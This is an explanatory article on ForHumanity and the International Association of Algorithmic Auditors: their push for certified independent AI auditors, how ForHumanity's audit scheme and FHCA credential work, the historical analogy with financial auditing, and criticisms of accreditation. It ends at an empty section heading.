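# ForHumanity, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors and the campaign for certified, independent AI auditors

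## The two organisations and the financial audit they take as a model

ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) are non-profit bodies that want trained outsiders to check AI systems, much as outside accountants check the books of listed companies. In this kind of AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system and the organisation behind it (the auditee), and reports whether they meet stated criteria. Campaigners want auditors who have passed courses and exams, are bound by a code of ethics, and have no other business with the auditee. ForHumanity's founder, Ryan Carrier, wants such audits to be mandatory for all high-risk AI systems. In the meantime, he hopes companies will buy them voluntarily, as he explained in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*.

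The campaign rests on a complaint that anybody can call anything an AI audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations doing AI audits or closely related work, describes the practice as so poorly defined that a company's claim to have been audited is hard to verify.

### A charity and a professional association

Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016, after 25 years in finance. He had been a vice president in Standard & Poor's index business and a director at Macquarie Bank, and then owned Nautical Capital, a hedge fund that used AI algorithms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Ryan Carrier*. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he said he "survived" the fund but didn't thrive. He was closing it in the year that Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release.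 He said people in finance constantly manage risk, but he saw nobody doing so in technology. He had two small sons and got scared, so he started a charity with "no money and no plan".

A year later, in 2017, ForHumanity first wrote about independent audit, which has been its main work since, according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). The organisation is a public charity under US tax law, with a sister association in France. Volunteers do much of the drafting, and their number has grown fast. Carrier was alone in March 2020, the 2023 manual counted more than 1,500 contributors, and ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) put the figure above 3,200 in July 2026. However, newcomers need only provide a contact address and sign a code of conduct, according to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, so the count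 is better evidence of interest than of expertise or hours worked.

The IAAA came later. Its founders include Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Eticas; Shea Brown, who runs another, BABL AI; Rumman Chowdhury, known for public tests of AI systems; and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The other founding members were Jenny Brennan, Divij Joshi, Jacob Metcalf, Ramak Molavi Vasse'i and Mona Sloane. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported a launch in late 2023, while Werner (2023), in *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association of Algorithmic Auditors*, put the founding at a conference in Barcelona in November 2022. Both are probably describing the same gradual start, since Galdon-Clavell told IAPP that the need became apparent in 2022 and that policymakers whom the group met in Barcelona and Brussels then encouraged it to set up a formal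 body.

She complained that companies were buying software to govern their AI, that the products worked in very different ways, and that nobody outside the vendors controlled their quality. Some of her clients had paid for a platform that was supposed to find and reduce bias, but her firm found that it was doing something else. Brown said that companies already run internal checks to protect themselves, whereas an algorithmic audit examines whether the system harms people outside the company.

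ForHumanity writes the requirements that auditors check against and trains and certifies individuals, but leaves the audits to other firms. The IAAA set out to be an association of auditors. Matsakis reported in *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* that it planned a code of conduct, a training curriculum and eventually a certification programme. Galdon-Clavell also spoke of investigating members who ignore the standards. Both organisations aim to certify auditors, and some people have been involved in both. Brown, for example, was a ForHumanity Fellow, one of its senior volunteers, in 2021.

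The IAAA had yet to carry out much of its programme in June 2025, when it supported Stanford University's *Stanford AI Auditing Conference* (2025) in Seville. One session covered whether and how anyone should accredit AI auditors. The participants then signed A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), which said the field lacked consistent terms, professional standards, agreed methods, and much agreement on what qualifications an auditor needs. These gaps were similar to those the founders had listed at the start.

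### Audit, assurance and assessment

ForHumanity had tried to settle the terminology four years earlier. In *Taxonomy*, Carrier and Brown (2021) used distinctions from financial auditing to sort services that were all called audits.

| | Audit | Assurance | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | Auditor, auditee and the "intended users", usually the public | The same three | Assessor and client |
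| Yardstick | Outside rules that the client either meets or fails | Outside rules, guidelines or standards that leave more to judgement | Often the assessor's own framework |
| Liability for a false verdict | Yes, to the intended users | Yes, to the intended users | None comparable, since the assessor certifies nothing |
| Reader of the report | The public | The public | The client |

Suppose a lender hires a firm to examine a model that scores loan applicants. The firm has done an audit if it measures the model against rules written by someone else, tells the public whether the model passes, and is liable for a wrong answer. If it instead reports privately, suggests repairs and helps to make them, it has done an assessment, even though its engineers might run the same tests.

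In Carrier and Brown's scheme, an audit differs from assurance because its criteria must allow a yes-or-no finding. They give the example of a rule that all employees must take a certain course. An auditor can establish whether all of them did, and the company can still choose to teach it in a classroom or online. The OECD's principles for trustworthy AI do not allow such a finding, so under this scheme a firm could offer assurance against them but not an audit. Carrier and Brown concluded that, by this standard, most services then examining AI were at best assessments or consulting.

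The public is an unusual third party to the scheme because it signs nothing and pays nothing. The auditee pays, and Carrier and Brown forbid any payment to the auditor beyond the audit fee. A private agreement between two companies does not obviously give a rejected loan applicant a claim against the auditor. Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its client Enron did, as proof that liability has real consequences for auditors. But Andersen worked under securities laws that exposed accountants to sanctions for misstatements, and an AI auditor would need an equivalent before the middle rows of the table meant much.

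Publication is also less certain than it appears in the table. Three months later, Carrier (2021) wrote in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* that disclosure of an audit follows the jurisdiction's rules and that some results may stay confidential. Where no law requires publication, an auditor could follow that guide and still not meet the earlier definition.

### Who does what in a US financial audit

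In American accounting, no single body does everything the campaign wants done for AI. Two kinds of rules apply: accounting standards govern how a company prepares its accounts, and auditing standards govern how the auditor checks them.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting standards. These standards and its predecessors' rules form the core of generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, requires listed companies to follow. The SEC could write its own standards but has historically accepted the private ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

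The states license accountants. State boards of accountancy certify and discipline individual accountants, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, and inspects and disciplines the firms (SEC chart, 2018). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 companies that issue securities, and it generally inspects other firms at least once every three years (IFAC, *Member Organizations*). The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. Most private companies' audits fall under a milder system, in which accounting firms review one another under a programme of the accountants' own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

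The audited company pays for all this checking of its accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million in audit fees in 2000.

In this comparison, ForHumanity would take the FASB's place and also examine individuals, while the IAAA most resembles the accountants' association. Neither can stop someone from practising, as a state board can, or inspect a firm, as the PCAOB can. ForHumanity expects national accreditation bodies and the licences under which firms use its criteria to provide that kind of supervision.

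Payment is the least favourable part of the analogy for the campaign. Carrier (2019), in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, contrasted ForHumanity with credit-rating agencies, which have a conflict of interest because they take fees from the companies they rate. The contrast may be fair to ForHumanity as a writer of rules, but the audit firms that apply those rules would still depend on fees from the companies they audit. Even for ForHumanity, the contrast was incomplete in 2019. Carrier expected part of its income to come from companies that licensed its logo after passing an audit, so more passes would have meant more revenue.

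Carrier concedes other differences. In the 2021 guide, he wrote that accounting is narrow and deep, while an AI audit draws on law, ethics and cybersecurity, so he expects teams of specialists. Accounting also changes slowly enough that someone who trained in the 1970s would still find much of what they learned useful. He compares the pace of change in AI to a complete overhaul of the tax code every few years.

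### Did voluntary audits come before the law?

ForHumanity has no power to compel anyone, so much depends on whether voluntary audits tend to become compulsory. Carrier thinks they did in finance. On the podcast Pondering AI, he said that companies adopted financial rules voluntarily in 1973, 1974 and 1975, before the SEC began requiring annual and quarterly reports (10-Ks and 10-Qs). He offered this as the precedent for taking AI audits to the market first. In his written accounts he also starts in 1973, when the accounting industry formed the FASB, and says that the SEC "eventually" required the FASB's standards.

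This history of audits is off by about forty years. The Securities Act of 1933 already required "an independent public or certified accountant" to attest to the accuracy of financial statements, as the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* recounts, and Congress created the SEC the following year. The 1973 change was in who wrote the accounting rules. Even Carrier's own guide quotes a member of the Wheat Committee, the panel behind the FASB, who recalled the work as a "last chance" to keep standard-setting in the private sector. This was an effort by accountants to keep a job under an existing regulator, not a case of companies volunteering before any regulator asked.

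Much of the claim holds if it is moved back to the 1930s. In 1932 the New York Stock Exchange began asking companies applying for a listing to agree to independent audits, and in 1933 it made audited statements part of the application. By then over 90% of listed companies had audits, according to the SEC Historical Society. *Public Company Auditing Around Securities Exchange Act*, a study of several decades of annual reports, states in its abstract that most public companies obtained audits before the SEC required them, so the mandate changed audit rates little. It adds that companies were already choosing auditors for signs of independence and competence. This history supports ForHumanity's case better than Carrier's account does.

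The 90% figure is weaker evidence that the voluntary audits produced the law. The accountants asked for the law, and their representative, Colonel Carter, told the Senate committee that almost all companies on the Exchange already had independent audits. He argued that public accountants would do the work better than the average government agency, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*. The committee considered at some length whether the benefit justified the cost to industry, according to the SEC's later Accounting Series Release 79. Some drafts of the bill included the option of having government staff do the audits instead. Given the same figure, Congress might have chosen government auditors, or required no audits because companies were already paying for them. Historians have not settled why it chose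 as it did; the foreword to Wiesen's *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (1978) says that consensus on Congress's intent "is lacking".

The accountants stood to gain from the law they proposed, though many of them disliked the liability and government control that might come with it. Galdon-Clavell and Brown also stand to gain from mandatory AI audits, since both run firms that sell them. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason for lawmakers to ask what the audits achieve before requiring them.

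The 1930s market also had two features that AI may lack. First, the Exchange could set one condition for every company that wanted a listing. The closest equivalent in AI is a large customer that refuses to buy unaudited products. Carrier says that purchasing departments have begun to ask vendors about bias, privacy and explainability, and ForHumanity's 2026 procurement guidance is meant to strengthen that pressure, but each buyer decides alone. Second, the people who relied on company accounts were investors, whose money the companies wanted. A job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm is not the vendor's customer, so the vendor has less reason to pay for an audit that would reassure them.

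Reporting on the IAAA's launch in 2023, Matsakis found that there were only a handful of reputable AI auditing firms and that leading AI companies rarely commissioned independent audits. When AI Data & Analytics Network asked Carrier for tangible results, he cited a certification scheme awaiting approval in Europe, groups that had licensed ForHumanity's work and more than 1,600 people in its training centre, but no completed audit.

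## How ForHumanity's Independent Audit of AI Systems works

ForHumanity calls its framework Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS). It consists of audit criteria and rules about who may audit against them and how. The criteria are grouped into certification schemes, most of which cover a particular law or subject. ForHumanity's *Projects* lists schemes for the EU AI Act, cybersecurity, online safety, hiring tools and the data-protection laws of seven jurisdictions, among others. According to *CORE AAA System Governance*, a general scheme on how a company governs its AI is the prerequisite for all the others.

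According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, anyone who joins the organisation can comment on draft criteria word by word. The board then votes on the standards every quarter, according to the organisation's *Authored work acceptable use standards*. Once a regulator has approved a scheme, only the regulator can change it. The audit manual, whose version 1.5 dates from 2023, gives the fullest account of the procedure.

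### Six roles and a three-party contract

ForHumanity divides the work among six parties, so that nobody writes the rules, helps a company to meet them and then judges the result.

| Role | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Certification body | Carries out the audit and issues or refuses the certificate |
| Pre-audit adviser | Helps the auditee to prepare, in private, without promising that it will pass |
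| Auditee | Discloses the system, supplies the evidence and makes any public disclosures |
| ForHumanity | Writes the criteria, trains and certifies individual auditors, and licenses firms |
| Accreditation body | Checks that certification bodies have enough skill and money for the job, and lists those under sanction |
| Government | Makes and enforces the law, and approves or rejects the criteria |

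Any firm that earns money from ForHumanity's criteria needs a criteria licence, including certification bodies, advisers, software vendors and commercial trainers. The licence is a contract over intellectual property, so a firm that audits AI against somebody else's rules doesn't need one. Licensees owe fees when they receive revenue, but the manual doesn't give the rate. The terms are non-negotiable and the same for every licensee.

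An adviser answers only to its client. The certification body also acts for the public, under the three-party contract that Carrier and Brown described. It may not coach the company during the audit, and it is liable for a false verdict unless the company hid part of the system, in which case the company is responsible. The manual does not specify who could sue a certification body, or for how much. Under the appeals procedure, auditees and certification bodies can ask ForHumanity to amend or suspend a criterion. ForHumanity then considers the interests of humanity, the auditee's ability to manage its risks and the certification body's exposure. Members of the public, such as a rejected job applicant who thinks a criterion is too weak, have no equivalent right.

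### From contract to certificate

The auditee begins by choosing what the auditor will examine, which ForHumanity calls the Target of Evaluation. The contract has to name the system, map the data that flows through it, specify where the processing begins and ends, and justify leaving out any neighbouring systems. ForHumanity forbids a boundary that would mislead the public. But the auditor examines only what is inside the boundary, so a company with five models could have just one of them certified. ForHumanity's *UK GDPR* makes the auditee responsible for having all the necessary systems audited.

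ForHumanity closes part of this gap in its UK data-protection scheme by requiring a company that buys in an AI component to show that the component has its own certificate. This stops a company from certifying a thin layer of software around somebody else's unexamined model. The first customers to seek a certificate may therefore have to wait for their suppliers' components to be certified.

The certification body then draws up a plan and collects evidence. ForHumanity recognises six kinds, and five of them are documents or records: contracts, correspondence, internal logs and databases, procedure manuals, and public disclosures. The sixth, "physical testing", can mean running technical tests, watching the company perform a task such as restoring a system from backup, or reading records of past events. The certification body decides which of these is sufficient, so an auditor could satisfy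 a criterion marked for physical testing by reading records alone.

A procedure manual must be detailed, current and in use to show that a company does something, and a high-level policy is not enough. For decisions, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, a record of the trade-offs and proof that somebody carried out the decision. A company fails if it identifies a risk and discusses a remedy but then does nothing.

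At the end of the audit, the auditee gets either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance listing the deficiencies, with no partial pass. If the contract provides for it, the certification body can also tell the auditee whether its compliance is merely sufficient or "mature". The report has a private version and a public one, and local law determines what the public one includes. The certification body keeps its copy for seven years, and ForHumanity can inspect reports and working papers.

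A certificate lasts twelve months unless the law sets another period. A significant change to the system, a new owner or a complaint may require recertification sooner. If the auditee stops monitoring the system, breaks its own performance limits or lets the system drift from its original purpose, the certification body can issue a written warning with a deadline. It can withdraw the certificate for the same failings, or for fraud, regulatory action or a successful lawsuit over the certified system. The certification body has discretion in all of this, so a company that lost a discrimination case over a certified tool would not automatically lose the certificate.

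### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

Each criterion contains one of three verbs, which determines how a company can satisfy it. SHALL marks a requirement that the law demands or that ForHumanity considers essential for protecting people. A company that fails to meet any of these requirements fails the audit.

SHOULD marks a recommendation. The company complies either by following it or by recording that it accepts the risk of not following it and why it finds that risk tolerable. MAY marks a free choice, and the company complies by writing down what it chose, with the pros and cons.

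So a certificate shows that a company met every SHALL requirement, but the company may have followed none of the recommendations. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in British corporate governance, under which listed companies may depart from the code if they give reasons. Shareholders can read those reasons and vote against the directors. An AI auditee's reasons, however, may appear only in the private version of the report, so people affected by the system cannot object to them.

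ForHumanity is also flexible about the committees it requires. Its schemes call for an Algorithmic Risk Committee, for matters such as bias, security and model validation, and an Ethics Committee, with specialist committees where the risk justifies them. But ForHumanity accepts that small or young companies may not manage this, and a company can replace any committee with one senior officer. The certification body itself drafts the letter that transfers the duties, and its report should note that the arrangement is riskier.

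Carrier pointed out on Pondering AI that no law specifies how far a model may drift before it has departed from its agreed purpose. He thinks engineers are not trained to choose that limit, so he gives the job to the Ethics Committee, whose members he wants to be confidential advisers rather than activists. When Axon's ethics board resigned over the chief executive's idea of putting Tasers on drones, Carrier thought the members had made a mistake. They should have advised the company on the consequences and, if they could not accept its decision, left quietly. This approach might well make managers more candid with the committee, but it also means that a body loyal to the company sets some of the limits that the auditor later holds the company to.

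### A CV-screening tool in the EU

An invented French retailer uses software to score the CVs of people applying to be store managers. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions*, a draft released in January 2026, covers 14 stages of working life, from job-seeking to dismissal. CV scoring comes under recruiting and hiring, and the definition includes any system that measures words or other features of a CV to rank, filter or classify candidates. The retailer is based in the EU, and the AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the tool meets both of ForHumanity's conditions for using the hiring scheme. The retailer must also pass either the CORE scheme or the EU AI Act scheme at the same time. ForHumanity suggests adding its data-protection, disability and cybersecurity schemes.

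Suppose the retailer also has a chatbot that questions applicants and a program that reads their social media. ForHumanity treats each as a separate use case with its own criteria. The retailer has to list every such tool, but the auditor can ignore any use case outside the Target of Evaluation.

The draft defines the use cases without giving their criteria, so the criteria and figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose one SHALL criterion requires the retailer to test for adverse impact, meaning that the software selects too few people from some group. In its July 2026 procurement guidance, ForHumanity leaves the threshold to the organisation's own Ethics Committee and mentions 70%, 80% and 90% as examples. The software shortlists 20% of the men and 15% of the women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the committee compares the rates this way, as American regulators do under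 their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, the test flags a problem with a threshold of 80% but not with one of 70%. The retailer would still have to obey discrimination law whatever threshold its committee picked.

A second illustrative criterion uses the word SHOULD and recommends checking whether high scorers turn out to be better managers. The retailer decides that it hires too few managers a year for the statistics to mean much, records this and accepts the risk. A third criterion uses MAY and concerns whether recruiters see exact scores or broad bands. The retailer chooses bands and notes the pros and cons.

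With a threshold of 70%, the retailer passes all three. Its tool is certified even though it favours men by a margin the retailer's own committee chose to tolerate, and nobody has established that the scores predict anything. ForHumanity's real catalogue may well be stricter on the last point. Its procurement guidance calls for a report on the system's logic that covers construct validity, which is how well a set of indicators represents something that can't be measured directly, such as managerial ability. An auditor would still need a standard for deciding whether the evidence in that report was good enough.

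### How much a yes tells the public

ForHumanity defends yes-or-no criteria partly on the grounds that an auditor who is liable for the verdict will be cautious when a rule is vague and presume that the company fails. Clear criteria protect companies from that caution. They should also leave auditors less room for leniency, let the public compare certified products, and give a court a definite statement to test.

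The argument about liability is sound but narrower than it seems. In the retailer's case, the certification body asserted that a committee had set a threshold and that the company had tested against it. A rejected applicant could prove that 70% was a poor threshold without showing that the auditor had said anything false.

The claim that certified systems are comparable is harder to support. Two certified hiring tools may have different thresholds and boundaries, and their owners may have declined different recommendations. The criteria also vary between countries. ForHumanity supports gender equality but says that, out of respect for national lawmaking, it will omit this principle from the criteria in countries that do not hold it. A buyer in another country could easily misread the resulting certificate.

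Auditors also have considerable discretion. Two auditors could agree that the minutes of a meeting exist but disagree about whether they record a real debate. ForHumanity supplies templates and notes on common mistakes to make such judgements more uniform, but these are guidance, and the certification body alone decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

These audits depend on knowing what to measure, and Rumman Chowdhury, one of the IAAA's founders, doubts that anyone does. In a LinkedIn post that the host of Pondering AI described to Carrier, she welcomed the growing interest in assessing AI but said she did not see rigorous, validated methods for doing it. She feared this would create a "false hope of remedy", in which people think somebody is dealing with a problem when nobody is.

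Carrier agreed. He listed work he thinks most companies do badly, including data quality, construct validity and bias mitigation, and added that data scientists do not learn discrimination law. He also argued that outside evaluation changes behaviour. He said people mean to do the right thing until they get busy or the boss wants the product next week, but they finish the job when they know a teacher or an auditor will check it.

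This is a good way to deal with a company that skips tests it could have run. But Chowdhury's complaint was about the tests themselves, which an auditor's independence does not improve. An independent auditor cannot reliably tell whether a CV score reflects ability if nobody has a validated way to do so.

ForHumanity could reply that financial auditors also deal with things they cannot measure. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad, and its auditor examines whether it made the estimate sensibly. But the bank eventually finds out how accurate its estimate was. The retailer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so a bad screening tool can look fine for years.

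Carrier has pointed out that data scientists often remove outliers to make a model more accurate on the remaining data, and that these outliers are often people with disabilities or members of minorities. A company could debate this trade-off, record it properly and accept it. If no SHALL criterion or law forbade the choice, the documents would be in order, but the tool would still misjudge those applicants. A regulator or court could at least learn from the record that the company knew whom it was excluding, which most rejected applicants could not prove today.

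*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes the "criterion audit", which is similar to ForHumanity's scheme. Shea Brown, who had earlier written the *Taxonomy* with Carrier, was a co-author. Both schemes borrow from financial audit and have an outside auditor check a company against stated criteria. Lam and colleagues derive the criteria from the applicable law instead of a licensed catalogue, and they show how to do this for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring tools. This makes the method easier to adapt, but any gaps in the law carry over to the audit. The New York law requires employers to publish comparisons of selection rates but sets no pass mark, so an auditor can confirm that the figures are right without finding that the tool is fair. Lam and colleagues are more cautious than ForHumanity about the comparison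 with accounting. They stress that an audit's effectiveness depends on quality controls like those in financial audit, which AI auditing has only begun to develop.

### Approval and take-up

ForHumanity could gain official standing through data-protection law, because regulators in the UK and the EU can approve certification schemes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart. It has submitted version 2.6 of its UK scheme to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and in July 2026 it still listed the status as "in progress". Under the letters A to H, the ICO lists three approved schemes, none of them ForHumanity's. One is for companies that dispose of old IT equipment, and two concern age checks and age-appropriate design. Approval is also less settled than it was, because the ICO is reviewing all existing approvals after a change in the law in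 June 2025, according to its *Certification schemes register*.

In the EU, ForHumanity has submitted a scheme for data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. In December 2025 it was still describing what would happen "if approved". Other organisations can also use the European route. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued opinions on the Brand Compliance scheme in December 2024, on French and German schemes in 2025, and on the Europrivacy scheme in April 2026.

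The EU AI Act may create less demand for outside auditors than the campaign would like. ForHumanity has written schemes for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* acknowledges that a company may show conformity either by assessing itself or by going to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. Article 43 of the Act, as passed in 2024 and before the 2026 amendments, lets providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring. A provider needs a notified body for a high-risk biometric system if it has not fully applied the official technical standards, or if no such standards exist. AI inside products such as medical devices needs one where the law on those products already requires it. Under those rules, the supplier of the French retailer's CV software could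 do the conformity assessment itself, and a ForHumanity audit would be optional.

No public figure exists for the number of certificates issued under ForHumanity's schemes, and there may have been none. There is demand for AI certificates in general, however. CPA Practice Advisor reported in 2026 that two makers of finance and accounting software, Fieldguide and BlackLine, had obtained certificates under AIUC-1, a rival scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. In October the American accountants' association joined with the company on an assurance certification. It covers the business risk of AI systems and agents, which customers paying for the software have their own reasons to worry about.

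## What makes someone a certified AI auditor

Much of an AI audit depends on the auditor's judgement, so ForHumanity and the IAAA both propose certifying people to tell good auditors from bad ones. But "certified" can mean several things, and ForHumanity's documents don't clearly distinguish between them. Its code of ethics refers to the "accreditation" of individuals, and a ForHumanity "licence" is only permission to use its criteria.

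| | What it shows | Effect of losing it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course certificate | Somebody finished a course and passed its test | Little | ForHumanity's introductory certificates for executives |
| Professional credential | Somebody passed an exam and accepted a code that the issuer can enforce | The person loses the title but can still do the work | ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA) |
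| Accreditation | A national body found a firm competent and impartial | The firm loses its recognised status, and in some fields the right to certify | Firms that certify how companies manage AI |
| Licence to practise | The state allows somebody to do the work | The person must stop | Certified public accountants in the US |

ForHumanity offers course certificates and a professional credential, and leaves accreditation to national bodies. The IAAA set out to create a credential.

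### How to become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor

ForHumanity calls the FHCA the "gold standard" of its certifications. All candidates start with a course on the foundations of independent audit, which teaches ForHumanity's own texts, such as Carrier and Brown's *Taxonomy*, and the explanatory parts of its audit manuals. ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)* lists the course as 14 hours over two days for €120 before tax. Much of that page is still placeholder text, so the price may not be final.

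The candidate then takes at least one specialist course. The 2023 audit manual listed five that led to the FHCA: the GDPR, the UK's Children's Code, disability inclusion, New York City's bias-audit law and the EU AI Act. In May 2026 the welcome page of ForHumanity's online university showed all but the disability and AI Act courses. The page also listed courses in risk management and algorithm ethics, which are separate expert certificates in the manual.

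Most of the teaching consists of recorded lectures, each with a quiz of about ten questions. Candidates who score at least 70% on every quiz can sit the final exam, which is closed-book and supervised. ForHumanity offers the exam on most Fridays, and its manual gives no pass mark for it. Candidates pay a fee for certification. Once certified, they must take continuing education, keep up with changes in the law, and answer quarterly quizzes on the code of ethics.

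This route tests people's knowledge of ForHumanity's system, but they can qualify without having audited anything. American states generally require accountants to have a degree, pass a national exam and do at least a year of supervised work. In its manual, ForHumanity mentions degrees and apprenticeships only as further requirements it "can imagine" as the field progresses. Apprenticeships would be hard to arrange now because they need experienced auditors with real audits to work on, and ForHumanity may not yet have any completed audits.

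ForHumanity doesn't publish the number of FHCAs. Carrier's figure of more than 1,600 people in its training centre is for learners, some of whom may have taken only an introductory course. A certification body needs FHCAs on its staff to issue ForHumanity certificates.

### The code of ethics and its penalties

The *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, written by an ethics committee that Joshua Bucheli chaired, puts the public ahead of the auditor's employer and client. An FHCA may not pass a company that has failed, or fail one that has passed. The second rule exists because a company's opponents might also pressure the auditor.

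Suppose an FHCA sees a colleague approve evidence without reading it. Under the code, the FHCA should point out the breach and help put it right. If that is impossible, the FHCA should give the colleague a few days to admit the breach to the Ethics Committee, and report it if they don't. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but it also gives a dishonest colleague time to alter the file.

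The Ethics Committee must have at least five members, including two or more from the board but not the executive director. It can accept complaints from the public and call witnesses. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent bar, which the board must confirm, and ForHumanity promises to publish them. It can also bar a licensed firm's directors from serving as directors of any other licensee. The right to appeal is unclear. Under one passage, someone who loses the title can appeal to the executive director or the board, but under another, the committee or the board decides whether to allow an appeal.

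Some of the offences are vague, such as behaviour that "discredits" ForHumanity or the auditing profession. The code also tells FHCAs to challenge anything that harms the public, so the rule is probably not meant to silence critics. But an FHCA who thought one of ForHumanity's schemes was too weak might hesitate to say so in public, because ForHumanity would judge any resulting complaint.

### What the IAAA has delivered

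There is little public record of the IAAA carrying out its 2023 plans for a code of conduct, training, certification and investigations of members. Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* (2024), an entry last modified in April 2025, describes the association as the "only global professional body" for algorithmic auditors, though ForHumanity might dispute that. The entry also describes the IAAA as equipping auditors through professional certification, but doesn't name an exam or a qualification.

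The association's best-documented work is bringing people together and supporting legislation. Galdon-Clavell represented it in the opening session of the June 2025 conference in Seville, alongside speakers from Stanford University and the EU's Joint Research Centre. In April 2025, Brown testified in favour of a Californian bill on AI auditors. He also attended as the IAAA's representative, according to *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025).

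In January 2026 Brown's firm, BABL AI, updated its announcement of the IAAA's founding. According to Werner's updated page, the firm is still taking part in "global discussions" about training and certifying auditors. The page doesn't mention an IAAA credential, which would be odd if the association had launched one, though it doesn't prove that none exists. There is also no publicly known investigation of an IAAA member.

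### Rival credentials from older professions

ISACA, an association best known for certifying IT auditors, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor, which normally requires five years of relevant experience. Holders have therefore usually done audits, though perhaps never of AI. The entry rule excludes a statistician who has spent ten years measuring bias in hiring software but never qualified as an auditor, whereas ForHumanity would admit that person.

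ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to firms rather than individuals. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation manages its AI. These bodies must show, among other things, that their audit teams are competent. Accounting firms are entering this market, and *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (CPA Practice Advisor, July 2026) reports on one of them. A certificate for good management does not establish that any particular model is fair or safe.

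### Would a credential make audits better?

Campaigners argue that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor today. They say a credential would show who is competent, and a professional body could discipline people who do bad work.

For the most part, anyone can use the title. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) found that lawmakers had focused on auditors' independence. New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act had rules on who was eligible, but there was no consensus on how to perform an audit, so auditors had to work out their own procedures.

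That lack of consensus makes it hard to design a credential that measures competence. An examiner can test whether a candidate knows the GDPR or ForHumanity's six kinds of evidence. But there is no agreed method to test for answering harder questions, such as whether the French retailer's CV scores predict good managers. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to the state's bill in July 2025. Its witness called a registry "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

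One reply is that an exam can cover settled subjects such as the law, basic statistics and how to handle evidence. Carrier also expects teams of specialists to do the audits, so no single FHCA needs to know everything. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the title is evidence of less expertise than the public is likely to assume. A better test of any credential would be to plant known faults in several AI systems, give the systems to certified and uncertified auditors, and compare what each group finds. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

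*Who Audits the Auditors?*, the best-known survey of the field, is cautious about accreditation. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini gathered 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading practitioners for the paper, first presented in 2022. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and a formal way to evaluate auditors and "potentially" accredit them. Their caution makes sense, because it is difficult to examine people on standards that haven't been written. The respondents worked in auditing or close to it, so the survey is evidence of what practitioners favour, not of whether accreditation improves audits.

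Discipline works only if losing the title harms the auditor. A barred FHCA can't sign ForHumanity certificates but can still audit AI against another organization's rules. The penalty would become serious if large customers insisted on FHCAs.

### Who might lose, and who might gain

Some of the most influential examinations of AI came from people with no audit qualification. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Two years later, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Critics worry that a certified profession would shut out this kind of work.

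A voluntary credential wouldn't stop a journalist from publishing, but it could do harm if companies used it to dismiss outsiders' findings, or if lawmakers gave access to data only to credential holders. Costanza-Chock and her colleagues also wanted auditors to involve the people most likely to be harmed by AI, which exams on law and evidence do little to encourage.

Another concern is that the founders have a financial interest. BABL AI sells consulting and online courses as well as audits, and ForHumanity charges for certification, so both would profit if employers or regulators started to demand credentials. They can reply that doctors and accountants also wrote their own exams, because outsiders didn't know enough to do it.

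But established professions are only a partly reassuring precedent. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing cited research in which licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%. Stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the twelve studies the report reviewed on that question. Most of those occupations have little in common with AI auditing. A voluntary credential should also raise prices less than a licence does, though it is less able to keep bad auditors out.

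### What governments have done

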